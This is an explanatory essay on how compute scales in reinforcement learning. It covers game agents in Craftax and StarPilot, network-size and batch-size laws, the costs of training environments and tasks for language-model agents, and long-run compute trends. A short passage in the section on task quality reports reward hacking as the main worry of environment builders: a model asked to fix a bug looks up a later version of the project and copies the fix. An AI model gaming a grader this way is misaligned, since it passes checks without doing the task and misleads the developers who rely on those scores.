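The learning algorithm was A2C, an older and simpler relative of PPO. It collects 16 steps from each copy of the game, learns from them once and discards them. Unlike PPO, it doesn't limit how much an update can change the policy.

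Zheng and colleagues first searched for good settings in each game. At each of seven compute budgets from 10^14 to 10^17 FLOPs, they tried all 196 combinations of seven learning rates, seven batch sizes and four network sizes, running each with several random seeds. Reinforcement learning results vary so much between seeds that the best-looking combination is often not the best one. They therefore resampled the seeds 1,000 times, recorded the best-scoring combination each time, and fitted their curves to all of those combinations.

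The best learning rate hardly changed with the budget, but the best batch size grew by a factor of about 2.5 in StarPilot and 1.8 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute. This agrees with the tests by Beukman and colleagues, in which longer runs needed more experience for the same amount of policy change.

To check the curves, Zheng and colleagues fitted them to budgets up to 10^16 FLOPs and predicted the settings for 10^17. In StarPilot the predicted settings scored 32.0, compared with 32.3 for the best combination in the search. In Craftax the scores were 63.5 and 64.8.

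This search would have been impractical on a slow simulator. At 10^17 FLOPs, a Craftax agent of about the best size trains for about 9 billion steps, and the search at that budget alone takes 980 runs, with five seeds per combination. At the original Crafter's speed, one run would take about 67 days, and all 980 would take 180 years if run one after another. At the speed that Matthews and colleagues measured for Craftax, one run takes about 10 hours, and all 980 take a little over a year on one GPU or a few days on a hundred.

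By the same count, the search for one game still used about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOPs, 14 times as much as a single run at the largest budget in the study. Extrapolation saves compute only if the final run is much larger than that, or if other people reuse the results.

### Splitting the budget

In the second stage, Zheng and colleagues fixed the budget and varied the network's width, using the settings from the first stage. A wider network uses more compute per step, so it trains for fewer steps. At each of six budgets from 10^15 to 10^18 FLOPs, they trained several widths with ten seeds each, fitted a parabola to the results and took its peak as the best size.

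The best compute per step, M, grew in proportion to C^0.44 in StarPilot and C^0.43 in Craftax, where C is total compute. The number of steps, D, is C divided by M, so its best value grew as about C^0.56. With ten times the compute, the best plan is therefore to use a network that needs about 2.7 times as much compute per step and train it for about 3.7 times as many steps.

The table below uses the fitted law for Craftax.

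| Compute budget (FLOPs) | Best network (FLOPs per step) | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | about 1.5 million | about 670 million |
| 10^17 | about 11 million | about 9 billion |
| 10^19 | about 78 million | about 130 billion |

The law was fitted to budgets up to 10^17 FLOPs and tested at 10^18. In Craftax, the predicted network size was within 3% of the best one found. In StarPilot, it was 31% too large, but an agent of the predicted size performed almost as well as the best. Performance changes slowly near the peak of the parabola, so a rough estimate of the best size is usually good enough.

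### An Elo rating for games without an opponent

Zheng and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from board games, because average score does not rise steadily with skill and Hilton and colleagues' replacement for it cannot be used to predict new scores.

Zheng and colleagues set aside 1,024 copies of the game for testing, and every trained agent played all of them. They compared each pair of agents copy by copy, counting a higher score as a win and a tie as half a win for each. For example, an agent that scores more than another on 600 copies, less on 400 and the same on 24 has a win rate of 612 out of 1,024, or about 60%, which corresponds to a lead of 69 rating points. They then fitted one rating per agent to all the win rates, with a random policy at zero.

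The size of a win does not affect the rating, so the designers' choice of rewards distorts the curve less. An achievement worth 8 points counts the same as one worth 1 point if either is enough to win. In both games the ratings rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. At that rate, an agent beats one with half as much compute on about 60% of copies. When Zheng and colleagues fitted the same kind of line to average score, it predicted poorly beyond the fitted data in StarPilot and did not fit the existing data in Craftax.

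The rating only ranks an agent against the others in the study, so we can't tell from it which floor the agent can reach or which monsters it can beat.

### Ten and a hundred times the budget

Zheng and colleagues fitted the rating line to budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOPs, then compared it with runs at 10^18 and 10^19 FLOPs. At 10^19 FLOPs they trained only the network size their law recommended for each game, with ten seeds.

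| | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOPs: predicted Elo | 1,152 | 2,043 |
| 10^18 FLOPs: best Elo found | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| 10^19 FLOPs: predicted Elo | 1,393 | 2,267 |
| 10^19 FLOPs: Elo reached | 1,312 | 2,186 |

At 10^18 FLOPs, the line's forecast was about 40 points too high for one game and 45 too low for the other. At 10^19, it was about 80 points too high for both, which means an agent as good as predicted would have beaten the real one on about 61% of test copies, compared with 50% if the forecast had been perfect.

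That error is small compared with ratings of 1,300 and 2,200, which are measured from random play, but it is larger compared with the gain from the last tenfold increase in compute. Among agents of the recommended size, that increase added 210 points in StarPilot, not far below the 241 that the line implies, but only 123 in Craftax, where the line implies 224. Returns in Craftax may be starting to diminish, or the recommended size or settings may have been slightly off at that scale, but one budget per game is too little data to tell.

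The Craftax agent nevertheless set a record, averaging 54.0% of the maximum reward after 135 billion steps. Zheng and colleagues give the previous best as 20.6%, which Hamon's transformer reached after 4 billion steps.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the record run had 34 times as much practice. Their aim was to use compute well, not to save steps. But extra practice does not explain all of the gain. Their best setting at 10^17 FLOPs averaged 64.8 points, or 29% of the maximum, with roughly 9 billion steps. The agent that Matthews and colleagues trained for 10 billion steps in 2024 scored below Hamon's. The plateau that Matthews and colleagues saw probably came more from their network and settings than from the game.

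### When the smaller network won

The best network size grew steadily with compute, except in one case in Craftax. There, the larger of two networks did better at 10^14 FLOPs, the smaller at 3 × 10^14, and the larger again at 10^15.

Zheng and colleagues trace this to how the game begins. On most floors, the player has to defeat eight monsters before the way down opens. On the first floor, the way into the dungeon is open from the start but lies inside a mountain. Agents learn to fight first because fighting is easier to learn than finding the entrance. Once they learn to enter the dungeon, which gives more reward, they stop fighting, so their success at the fighting achievements falls as their success at entering the dungeon rises.

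Zheng and colleagues conjecture that an agent that replaces one skill, such as fighting, with another needs more practice but not a larger network, because it can reuse the capacity the old skill took up. A smaller network gets more steps for the same compute. The success rates support this conjecture, but Zheng and colleagues did not test it with an experiment that changes the rules.

Matthews and colleagues had already noticed the same swap in 2024, when their stronger agents defeated fewer zombies as training went on. They considered it reasonable, since zombies appear only on the first floor and the rewards underground are larger. An ideal player would collect both rewards, but an agent that often dies early may well do better by skipping the zombies.

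Because of this exception, Zheng and colleagues left the smallest budget out of their Craftax fit. Anyone who tested only budgets up to 3 × 10^14 FLOPs would have concluded that a bigger budget calls for a smaller network. A law fitted above the reversal cannot predict whether another will occur at larger budgets, for instance when agents start to master the lower floors.

### Ray interference

Zheng and colleagues compare the swap to ray interference, which Schaul, Borsa and colleagues describe as a cause of plateaus (*Ray Interference*, 2019). The interference occurs when skills compete for the same parameters and the agent generates its own training data.

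Their smallest example is an agent that sees one of two signals and has to press the matching one of two buttons. Some of its parameters belong to one signal, but one parameter is shared and tilts the agent towards one button whatever the signal. Let p be the chance of a correct answer to the first signal and q the chance for the second. With u = p(1 − p) and v = q(1 − q), ordinary policy-gradient training changes them at these speeds:

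speed of p = u × (2u − v)

speed of q = v × (2v − u)

If v is more than twice u, p falls. Under the equations, if the agent starts with p at 10% and q at 30%, q rises to about 86% while p falls to about 7%. Total progress then slows to roughly a ninth of its fastest rate, and the agent properly learns the first signal only after this plateau.

The plateau comes from the way the agent collects its data. It gets a reward only when it presses the right button, so a skill it rarely shows gives it little to learn from, and the stronger skill takes over the shared parameter. If a teacher gives the right answer every time, the two skills still conflict but there is no plateau. Using a separate network for each signal also removes the plateau. With more signals, the agent goes through several plateaus, and with eight signals, each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the last.

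The plateaus that Beukman and colleagues studied had large gradients and policies that kept changing. Ray interference instead produces plateaus with tiny gradients and a policy that hardly moves, so collecting a larger batch would not help much. Measuring how far the policy moves between updates could therefore help distinguish the two kinds of plateau.

Craftax matches the theory only partly. In the button example, the agent returns to the neglected skill once it has mastered the other. Zheng and colleagues show the agent dropping the fighting skill, but they did not measure whether the gradients of the two skills conflict. They conclude that no single scaling law is likely to hold for every environment, because the order in which an agent learns skills depends on the game's rules and rewards.

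### The simulator is missing from the law

The formula C = M × D includes only the network's arithmetic, so with the same network, a step of Craftax counts as the same amount of compute as a step of StarPilot, or of a game that runs a thousand times slower. This is a fair approximation when the simulator takes little time. In Craftax, whether it does depends on the budget.

The JAX version of Craftax runs at about 300,000 steps per second on an RTX 3090 without any learning, according to *craftax.cu autocuda results* (brycelelbach, 2026). Suppose the same card performs 10^13 useful FLOPs per second for the network.

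| Compute budget (FLOPs) | Steps | Time for the simulator | Time for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 670 million | 37 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10^17 | 9 billion | 8 hours | 3 hours |
| 10^19 | 135 billion | 5 days | 12 days |

In the smallest runs, the simulator would take more than 20 times as long as the network. If the budget is a fixed amount of GPU time rather than a fixed number of FLOPs, the best network should then be larger than the law gives, as with other slow simulators. The difference is much smaller at 10^19 FLOPs, so the best network for a budget measured in time would probably grow more slowly with that budget than C^0.43.

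With a faster simulator, the two measures would agree again. The same list includes a CUDA rewrite of Craftax that reaches 54 million steps per second on a newer GPU. At that speed, simulating the record run's 135 billion steps would take about 42 minutes.

### The same questions for value-based learning

A2C uses each step once, so its only choice is between a larger network and more steps. The value-based methods that Fu and colleagues studied on simulated robot tasks can also learn from each step several times. Rybkin and colleagues had already shown that small runs of these methods predict larger ones, but with the network size fixed. Fu and colleagues added network size, and fitted the number of steps needed to reach a given performance with

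steps needed = minimum + (a / σ)^α + (b / N)^β

where σ is the number of updates per step, N is the size of the network, and the other letters are constants for each task. More updates or a larger network reduce the number of steps, but never below the minimum. On average over four tasks, the formula was off by 10% for the combinations used to fit it, 15% for combinations in between and 18% for combinations outside that range.

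Fu and colleagues found an effect of batch size unlike any in the A2C study. Small networks got worse with large batches. Their training error fell, but their error on held-out data rose.

To find out why, they trained a second network on the same targets, which come partly from the agent's own predictions, without letting it influence the agent. When a small network had produced the targets, the second network also did poorly on the held-out data, whatever its size. When a large network had produced them, even a small second network did well. The poor results therefore came mainly from the targets. A large batch makes a network fit its targets more precisely, which does harm if the targets are bad.

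The best batch size grows with the network and shrinks as the agent makes more updates per step. With eight updates per step, it was about 40 times larger for the largest network than for the smallest. The formula for the best size was off by 49% on average, but a batch up to twice the recommended size needed only about 16% more steps. Batches 8 to 16 times too small needed 52% more.

Fu and colleagues also count the resources each simulated step uses in one version of their budget, which Zheng and colleagues leave out. The two sets of laws are hard to compare further because the value-based experiments used at most eight updates per step on a handful of robots, and nobody has fitted laws for both kinds of algorithm on the same game.

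## Language-model agents: when the model costs more than its environment

The agents that played Hex and Craftax had small networks and learned from scratch. A large language model has billions of parameters, and developers first pretrain it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They then use reinforcement learning to train it on tasks that a program can check, such as solving a maths problem or repairing code. At this stage, running the model usually takes far more compute than running its environment.

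### A container and a grader

For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build such tasks. The environment is often a Docker container, an isolated system with its own files and programs. A task adds written instructions and a grader that scores the result.

In a code-repair task, the container holds a software project with a known bug. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands, and the grader then runs the project's tests. Other environments are copies of websites or office programs. On a copy of Airbnb, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates. One website copy can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding container often supports only one.

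An environment step here is one command and the container's output. An attempt may have only a few dozen steps, but the model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning between them.

Most open-source training uses some form of Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Kinetix's level selection favoured levels that the agent won about half the time for the same reason.

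### What one task costs

In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the compute that one task uses:

64 attempts × 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $480

If a lab uses each task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. The three work at Mechanize, which builds these environments, and they conclude that labs should spend more on them, so their inputs need checking.

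The $15 was the price xAI charged for output from its Grok 4 model. Erdil and colleagues use it because a company that trains on its GPUs cannot sell that capacity. But the price includes a markup, which Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks could easily be threefold. He discusses the estimate in the comments on his post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025).

Erdil and colleagues extrapolated the figure of 500,000 tokens from an average of about 100,000 for advanced tasks, assuming another year of fivefold growth. They took the 64 attempts from their account of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) say in *RL Systems Mind the Gap* that the usual number is 8 or 16, with 64 for hard tasks such as writing GPU programs.

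| Assumptions | Attempts | Tokens per attempt | Price per million tokens | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 64 | 500,000 | $15 | $480 |
| Length without the extrapolation | 64 | 100,000 | $15 | $96 |
| Usual number of attempts as well | 16 | 100,000 | $15 | $24 |
| Threefold markup removed as well | 16 | 100,000 | $5 | $8 |

Greenblatt's own range is $10 to $1,000 per task. The highest costs in the table are plausible for the hardest tasks, partly because they need more attempts. If the model solves a task 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 28% in 16 attempts and 73% in 64.

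The container costs much less than the model under any of these assumptions. If it rents for 20 cents an hour and the model writes 50 tokens per second, a million tokens take 5.6 hours. The container costs $1.11 for that time, compared with $5 to $15 for the tokens. In the $480 example, the 64 containers cost about $36. If running tests doubled the length of every attempt, the containers would cost $71.

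In the cost model (N + N_e) × E, the simulator term N_e is thus between a fourteenth and a fifth of N, even before counting the compute for learning. A free container would cut the cost by 7% to 18%, whereas a free simulator would cut it by nearly a third in Dota 2.

The environment can again take a larger share of the compute when the grader is a language model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) therefore counts the grader's compute as part of the training budget, alongside model size, attempts and learning updates.

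### Keeping the GPUs busy

Slow environments still cost money when expensive GPUs have to wait for them. Chen and colleagues describe the training system as a queue. One group of GPUs, the generator, runs the model to produce attempts, each in its own container (a sandbox), and another group, the trainer, uses them to update the model. The trainer sits idle if the generator is too slow, but if the generator is too fast, attempts wait in the queue and become outdated as the model changes.

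They measured this in training runs on code-repair tasks with large open models. The trainer was always waiting for the generator.

| Model | GPUs for training / generation | Trainer idle | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 64 / 192 | 30% | long reasoning, a few very slow attempts |
| GLM-5 | 128 / 128 | 74% | tasks too easy, growing number of commands |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 32–48 / 24 | 30–60% | growing length, limits on sandboxes |
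| Qwen3-235B Thinking, second system | 32 / 64 | 60% | long reasoning |

In the first run, the trainer could process 2.75 attempts per second, but the generator produced 1.95. If both speeds grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, moving 15 GPUs from training to generation would have equalized the two speeds and raised output by only about 8%. A similar change would have raised the GLM-5 run's output by about two thirds, although a model that size may not fit on the GPUs left for training.

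The tasks themselves also affected speed in the GLM-5 run. The model solved 55% of the problems on every attempt. The system discarded those attempts because the model could learn nothing from them, and a faster container would not have prevented this loss.

Stragglers, the slowest attempts, cause much of the waiting because a group is complete only when its last attempt finishes. In the third run, one straggler took 7,500 seconds. The first run started more attempts than it needed and discarded the unfinished ones, 60% of all attempts. This keeps the trainer supplied but wastes tokens and may favour tasks that the model can finish quickly.

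Occasional long container delays seem to matter more than the average time containers take. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports that setup and grading take a small share of each attempt on average but sometimes take very long. The system sets a separate time limit for each stage so that one stuck attempt does not hold up the rest.

Starting many containers at once often causes delays. When Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 attempts at a time, a limit on their account with the sandbox provider caused some sandboxes to fail and others to take an hour to start. Amazon's engineers built a service for such bursts, *Sandman* (2026), which delivered 10,000 sandboxes in 308 seconds, compared with 547 for a tuned competing system. Its typical delay per command was 2 milliseconds, compared with about 204 for the slowest system tested. Even the slowest system's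 delay would add only about 10 seconds to an attempt with 51 commands, the average late in the GLM-5 run.

Language-model agents run few environments compared with the batched simulators in earlier cases. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), which replaces full containers with a lighter form of isolation, collects 128 attempts per update. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports a total of over 100,000 sandboxes across all of a model's training and evaluation, while Kinetix ran ten times that number at once.

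To avoid idle time, most open-source systems now use PipelineRL. The generator keeps working while the trainer learns, and it switches to the new version of the model partway through its attempts. The generator's model can fall only a limited number of versions behind the trainer's, 16 in the first two runs above. A lag of about eight versions hurt OpenAI's Dota 2 training, so language models seem to tolerate old data better, perhaps because each update changes a pretrained model only slightly.

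Containers add a form of staleness that does not arise when a simple game is restarted. The system in the fourth run interrupts slow attempts, saves them and resumes them later, so a newer version of the model has to continue from files that an older version left half edited. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the run's low success rate.

### What 400,000 GPU-hours showed

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with compute in this kind of training. Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and measured its success rate on 1,000 problems held out from training. They fitted the results with a curve that levels off:

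R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after compute C, R_0 is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made 75% of the gain at three times C_mid and 90% at nine times.

The curve separates changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only help training reach it sooner. PipelineRL mainly sped up training, because it reduced idle time. A more precise calculation of the model's output probabilities raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the training method, and the choice of training objective also raised it. Larger batches and longer answers slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling, much as larger batches did in Kinetix, so short trial runs can favour the wrong settings.

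This division is not exact. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one at a time. Removing a choice from the full recipe made training less efficient in most cases but barely changed the performance ceiling, apparently because the other choices compensated.

To test the forecasts, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The model's results followed the prediction closely. Zheng and colleagues' test for Craftax was more demanding, with forecasts that reached 100 times beyond the fitted budgets. But this test shows that a developer can decide halfway through a long run whether the rest is worth paying for.

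A larger model that activates only part of its network for each token exceeded the 8-billion-parameter model's best result using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The ceiling is therefore specific to the model, tasks and training method.

A 2026 study examined how to divide the budget. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours and wrote the number of attempts as

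C = problems per batch × attempts per problem × updates

The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget, then levelled off at about 512 on problems that the model already solved 30% to 60% of the time. On hard problems it levelled off earlier, because many attempts went to problems the model could not solve at all.

Extra attempts mainly made the model more reliable on easy problems, while on hard ones they helped it find a first solution to more problems. They also reduced interference, in which learning to solve some problems made the model worse at others.

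Khatri and colleagues found that the number of attempts per problem hardly mattered, but they tested only 8 to 32 attempts and kept the batch size fixed. Cheng and colleagues tested up to 2,048. If their result holds for coding agents, the 64 attempts in Mechanize's estimate could be too few for a very large budget.

Both studies used problems that the model answers in one go, so training never had to wait for a container. Khatri and colleagues leave multi-step agents to future work. It is also an open question how pretraining changes these curves. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studies this with chess, where a program can check every move.

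### Are good tasks the scarce input?

More compute requires more training tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that with 6,000 training problems, performance improved up to 512 attempts per problem. With only 500 problems, it stopped improving at 256 attempts, and 512 led to overfitting, in which the model gets better at the training problems but worse at new ones.

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly paid $200 to $2,000 per task, and in rare cases $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. An environment can therefore be expensive to build even though a container costs little to run.

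Interviewees described quality control as the main bottleneck. Their most common worry was reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the project and copy the fix. Preventing this takes many rounds of testing. Tasks must also be possible but not too easy. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

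Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, estimated how many tasks large-scale RL training would need. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 maths problems, which would take a person about six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. The training used about 6 × 10^23 FLOPs. With a thousand times the compute, roughly what they assumed a leading lab uses for pretraining, the same ratio of tasks to compute gives 6,000 years of work, which they rounded up to 10,000.

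That is close to the 9,500 years of driving in Gigaflow, but Gigaflow generated its practice automatically. The comparison also understates how much practice language models get, because Barnett and colleagues count each task once, however many times the model attempts it.

If each task takes a person an hour, 10,000 years is about 88 million tasks. At $200 each, they would cost $17.5 billion, nearly as much as the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026. Mechanize proposes having models rebuild existing software, with the original program as the grader, because such tasks are easier to produce in bulk.

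The estimate may be too high. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train. Even if all of that compute went to reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1's ratio would imply about 1,000 years of tasks, or $1.8 billion at the same price. Anthropic could spend that much, since it had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

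Greenblatt agrees that better environments matter but doubts they will speed up AI progress beyond its existing trend. Companies were already improving their environments in 2024 and 2025, so that work helped produce the trend. He expects continued improvement to keep progress on trend, much as other hard-won advances have.

He also thinks that Mechanize overstated spending on the average environment by perhaps ten times or more. Companies can buy more GPUs from an established industry, but it takes time to expand the capacity to build good tasks. He therefore expects spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on reinforcement learning compute. This is more consistent with the interviews, in which the difficulty was finding and managing good work, than with Mechanize's view that the two kinds of spending should rise together. But if the supply of good tasks limits training,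 a lab may gain more from an extra dollar spent on tasks than on GPUs.

### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model from early 2025, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues estimate that this was 3.75% of its pretraining compute. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, June 2025) still described labs' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining.

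The share has since grown quickly in at least some models. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, its first reasoning model. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing blog.

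That example is one company adapting an existing model, so it does not show the share at the largest labs, which rarely publish the split. Even if they did, it would not cover all their spending. Epoch AI found that final training runs used only a small part of research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments use most of the rest.

In November 2026, the researcher Nathan Lambert warned that the newest forms of post-training, including reinforcement learning, were quickly moving out of reach for groups without large resources. Lambert (2026) compares the situation to pretraining at the start of 2023 in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. Fast simulators made reinforcement learning on games and robots possible with one graphics card, but reinforcement learning for large language models has become more expensive.

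### Ord's argument about information

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that a model learns very little from this compute. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Ord calculates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that a token supplies at most 16 bits of information early on and about 3 bits later, when the model can already predict much of the text.

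In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grader, a whole attempt supplies at most one bit of information. An attempt of 10,000 tokens gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than late pretraining. For an attempt of a million tokens, the gap is about three million times. An attempt can supply a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time, and at a 2% success rate it supplies at most 0.14 bits.

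Ord expects this to make models' skills narrower. Pretraining covers every subject people write about, while reinforcement learning mainly improves the skills its tasks exercise. Future gains on coding tests may therefore be a weaker guide to a model's other abilities than earlier gains were.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits and that a model may learn much less in pretraining. Ord also notes that graders can give partial credit, and that one bit about whether a program works may be worth more than many bits about the exact wording of a careless online comment.

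A large gap in information per token also does not show that the gains from reinforcement learning will shrink. If it needed 30,000 times more compute at every scale, each tenfold increase in compute would still bring the same improvement as before. Returns get worse only if the gap widens during training, which can happen when attempts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many updates.

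In a later essay, Ord used OpenAI's published results to estimate that raising a model's score on AIME, a maths competition, from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Letting the model think for longer achieves the same gain with 100 times more compute per answer. Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because labs had started from so little of it. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

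This is a stronger argument than the one about bits, and Khatri and colleagues' levelling-off curves are consistent with it. But their results also show that a better method or a larger model raises the level at which performance flattens, so a slope from one company's models on one maths test is a weak basis for a long forecast. Ord extended that slope to conclude that an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. That estimate also relies on a rough conversion between training and thinking time, based partly on Jones's experiments with Hex.

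Results so far show that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without better pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, as Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149.

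Ord does not dispute such gains, but he attributes much of them to longer reasoning, which customers pay for each time they use the model. The index scores are not enough to tell whether he is right, because Anthropic did not test all the models under the same settings.

One of Ord's premises no longer holds, though. He wrote that progress in scaling up pretraining had nearly stopped, which left further progress in AI to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in new data from OpenAI that its models' loss on a fixed set of computer code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Labs can now improve the model that reinforcement learning starts from, and a better starting model may make each attempt more useful.

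## Trends measured across the field and their use in forecasts

Researchers have compared many published systems to help forecasters estimate how quickly results like Gigaflow's or OpenAI Five's change from year to year. Their comparisons use three quantities that are easy to confuse. Steps per run measures how much practice an agent gets. FLOPs per run counts arithmetic operations, usually only those of the neural network. Cost per step is the money or machine time spent on each step, including the simulator's share.

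Training steps and compute don't always change in proportion. Gigaflow trained for a trillion steps, about a tenth as many as OpenAI Five. But even at peak speed, its eight A100s could have done only about 2 × 10^21 FLOPs during training, about a thirtieth of OpenAI Five's total.

### How quickly agents came to need less practice

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) measured how the number of steps needed for a given result fell over time. Dorner chose a target score and used training curves from published papers to find how many frames each agent needed to reach it. Dorner then fit an exponential curve to the lowest frame count achieved up to each publication date. Fixing the score avoids the question of whether an agent that scores twice as high is twice as skilled.

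| Tasks | Agent's input | Time for sample efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games (median score) | screen images | 10 to 18 months |
| Simulated robots | positions and speeds | 5 to 24 months, average 11 |
| Simulated robots | images | 4 to 9 months, average 5 |

The Atari range comes from the choice of target score. The doubling time was 11 months when the target was the score of DQN, the 2015 agent that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen, and 18 months when it was the score of C51, a stronger agent from 2017.

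Off-policy methods produced almost all of these gains, partly by training more on each frame. Two teams retuned the existing Rainbow agent to learn from very little experience, after which it needed less than a tenth as many frames. One team used 32 times as much compute per frame, so total compute may well have increased.

Dorner also warns that gains from easily generated samples can be mistaken for progress. Between 2015 and 2020, the largest number of frames used per Atari game rose 450-fold, from 200 million to 90 billion, doubling about every seven months. The best median score doubled about every 12 months when researchers could use any number of frames, but only about every 23 months when they kept to 200 million. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress came from training on more frames, and the rest from better algorithms and more compute. These growth rates are estimated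 from few data points. Separating the effect of more frames from other progress matters most for physical robots, which cannot collect billions of steps.

Training time is a poor guide to cost. DQN took 9.5 days to train on 200 million frames. In 2019, MuZero trained on 20 billion frames in 12 hours, processing 1,900 times as many frames per second. But MuZero ran on tens of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, so the cost per frame fell much less than the time per frame.

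The doubling times don't support long forecasts. On one task, in which a simulated robot learns to walk from images, the trend implied that within six and a half years an agent would need only a single sample. Dorner's data end in 2020, and the best result for the full set of Atari games dated from 2018. MEME later reduced the practice needed to beat human testers on every game, but that is a different target from the median score, so the result can't be added to the same trend.

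Fast simulators may since have reduced sample efficiency in some areas. Suarez recommends a single pass over each batch when a game runs fast, which usually means using more environment steps. Dorner's measure would show this as a decline even if training became quicker and cheaper.

### The compute trend that game agents led

The best-known measurement of FLOPs per run is OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis usually called *AI and Compute*. From 2012, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. It grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by self-play in 2017. A later addition to the analysis found that compute doubled only about every two years between 1959 and 2012.

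The game-playing agents AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero were at the top of the curve. OpenAI's explanation was that very large batches and methods that combine self-play with search let researchers use many more chips in parallel, whereas adding chips had previously brought diminishing returns.

OpenAI estimated training compute in two ways. The first multiplies the network's operations per example by the number of examples and the number of passes over them. The second multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

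Neither method measures simulation separately. For DQN, OpenAI counted the operations in 5 million learning updates but not those in the Atari emulator. The second method counts all the time a GPU is in use, so it would include a simulator that shares the GPU with the network. Moving a game from CPUs to a GPU could therefore make a run appear to use more compute even if the learning stayed the same.

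OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years, but game agents soon fell behind it. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, came out two years after AlphaGo Zero. Had the trend held, the largest run by then would have used about 130 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (alexlyzhov, 2021) estimates that AlphaStar used 2 × 10^23 FLOPs, about the same as AlphaGo Zero.

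Language models later used far more compute than both, but they also fell short of the old trend. If that trend had continued until July 2025, the largest run would have used about 50,000 times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest model in its table.

### Game and robot agents since 2019

Epoch AI's table of notable models, which runs to September 2025, includes no game or robot agent trained from scratch since 2019 with a higher estimate of training compute than AlphaStar's.

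| Agent | Task | Published | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's one-against-one agent | Dota 2 | August 2017 | 6.0 × 10^20 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | October 2017 | 6.5 × 10^20 |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | October 2019 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
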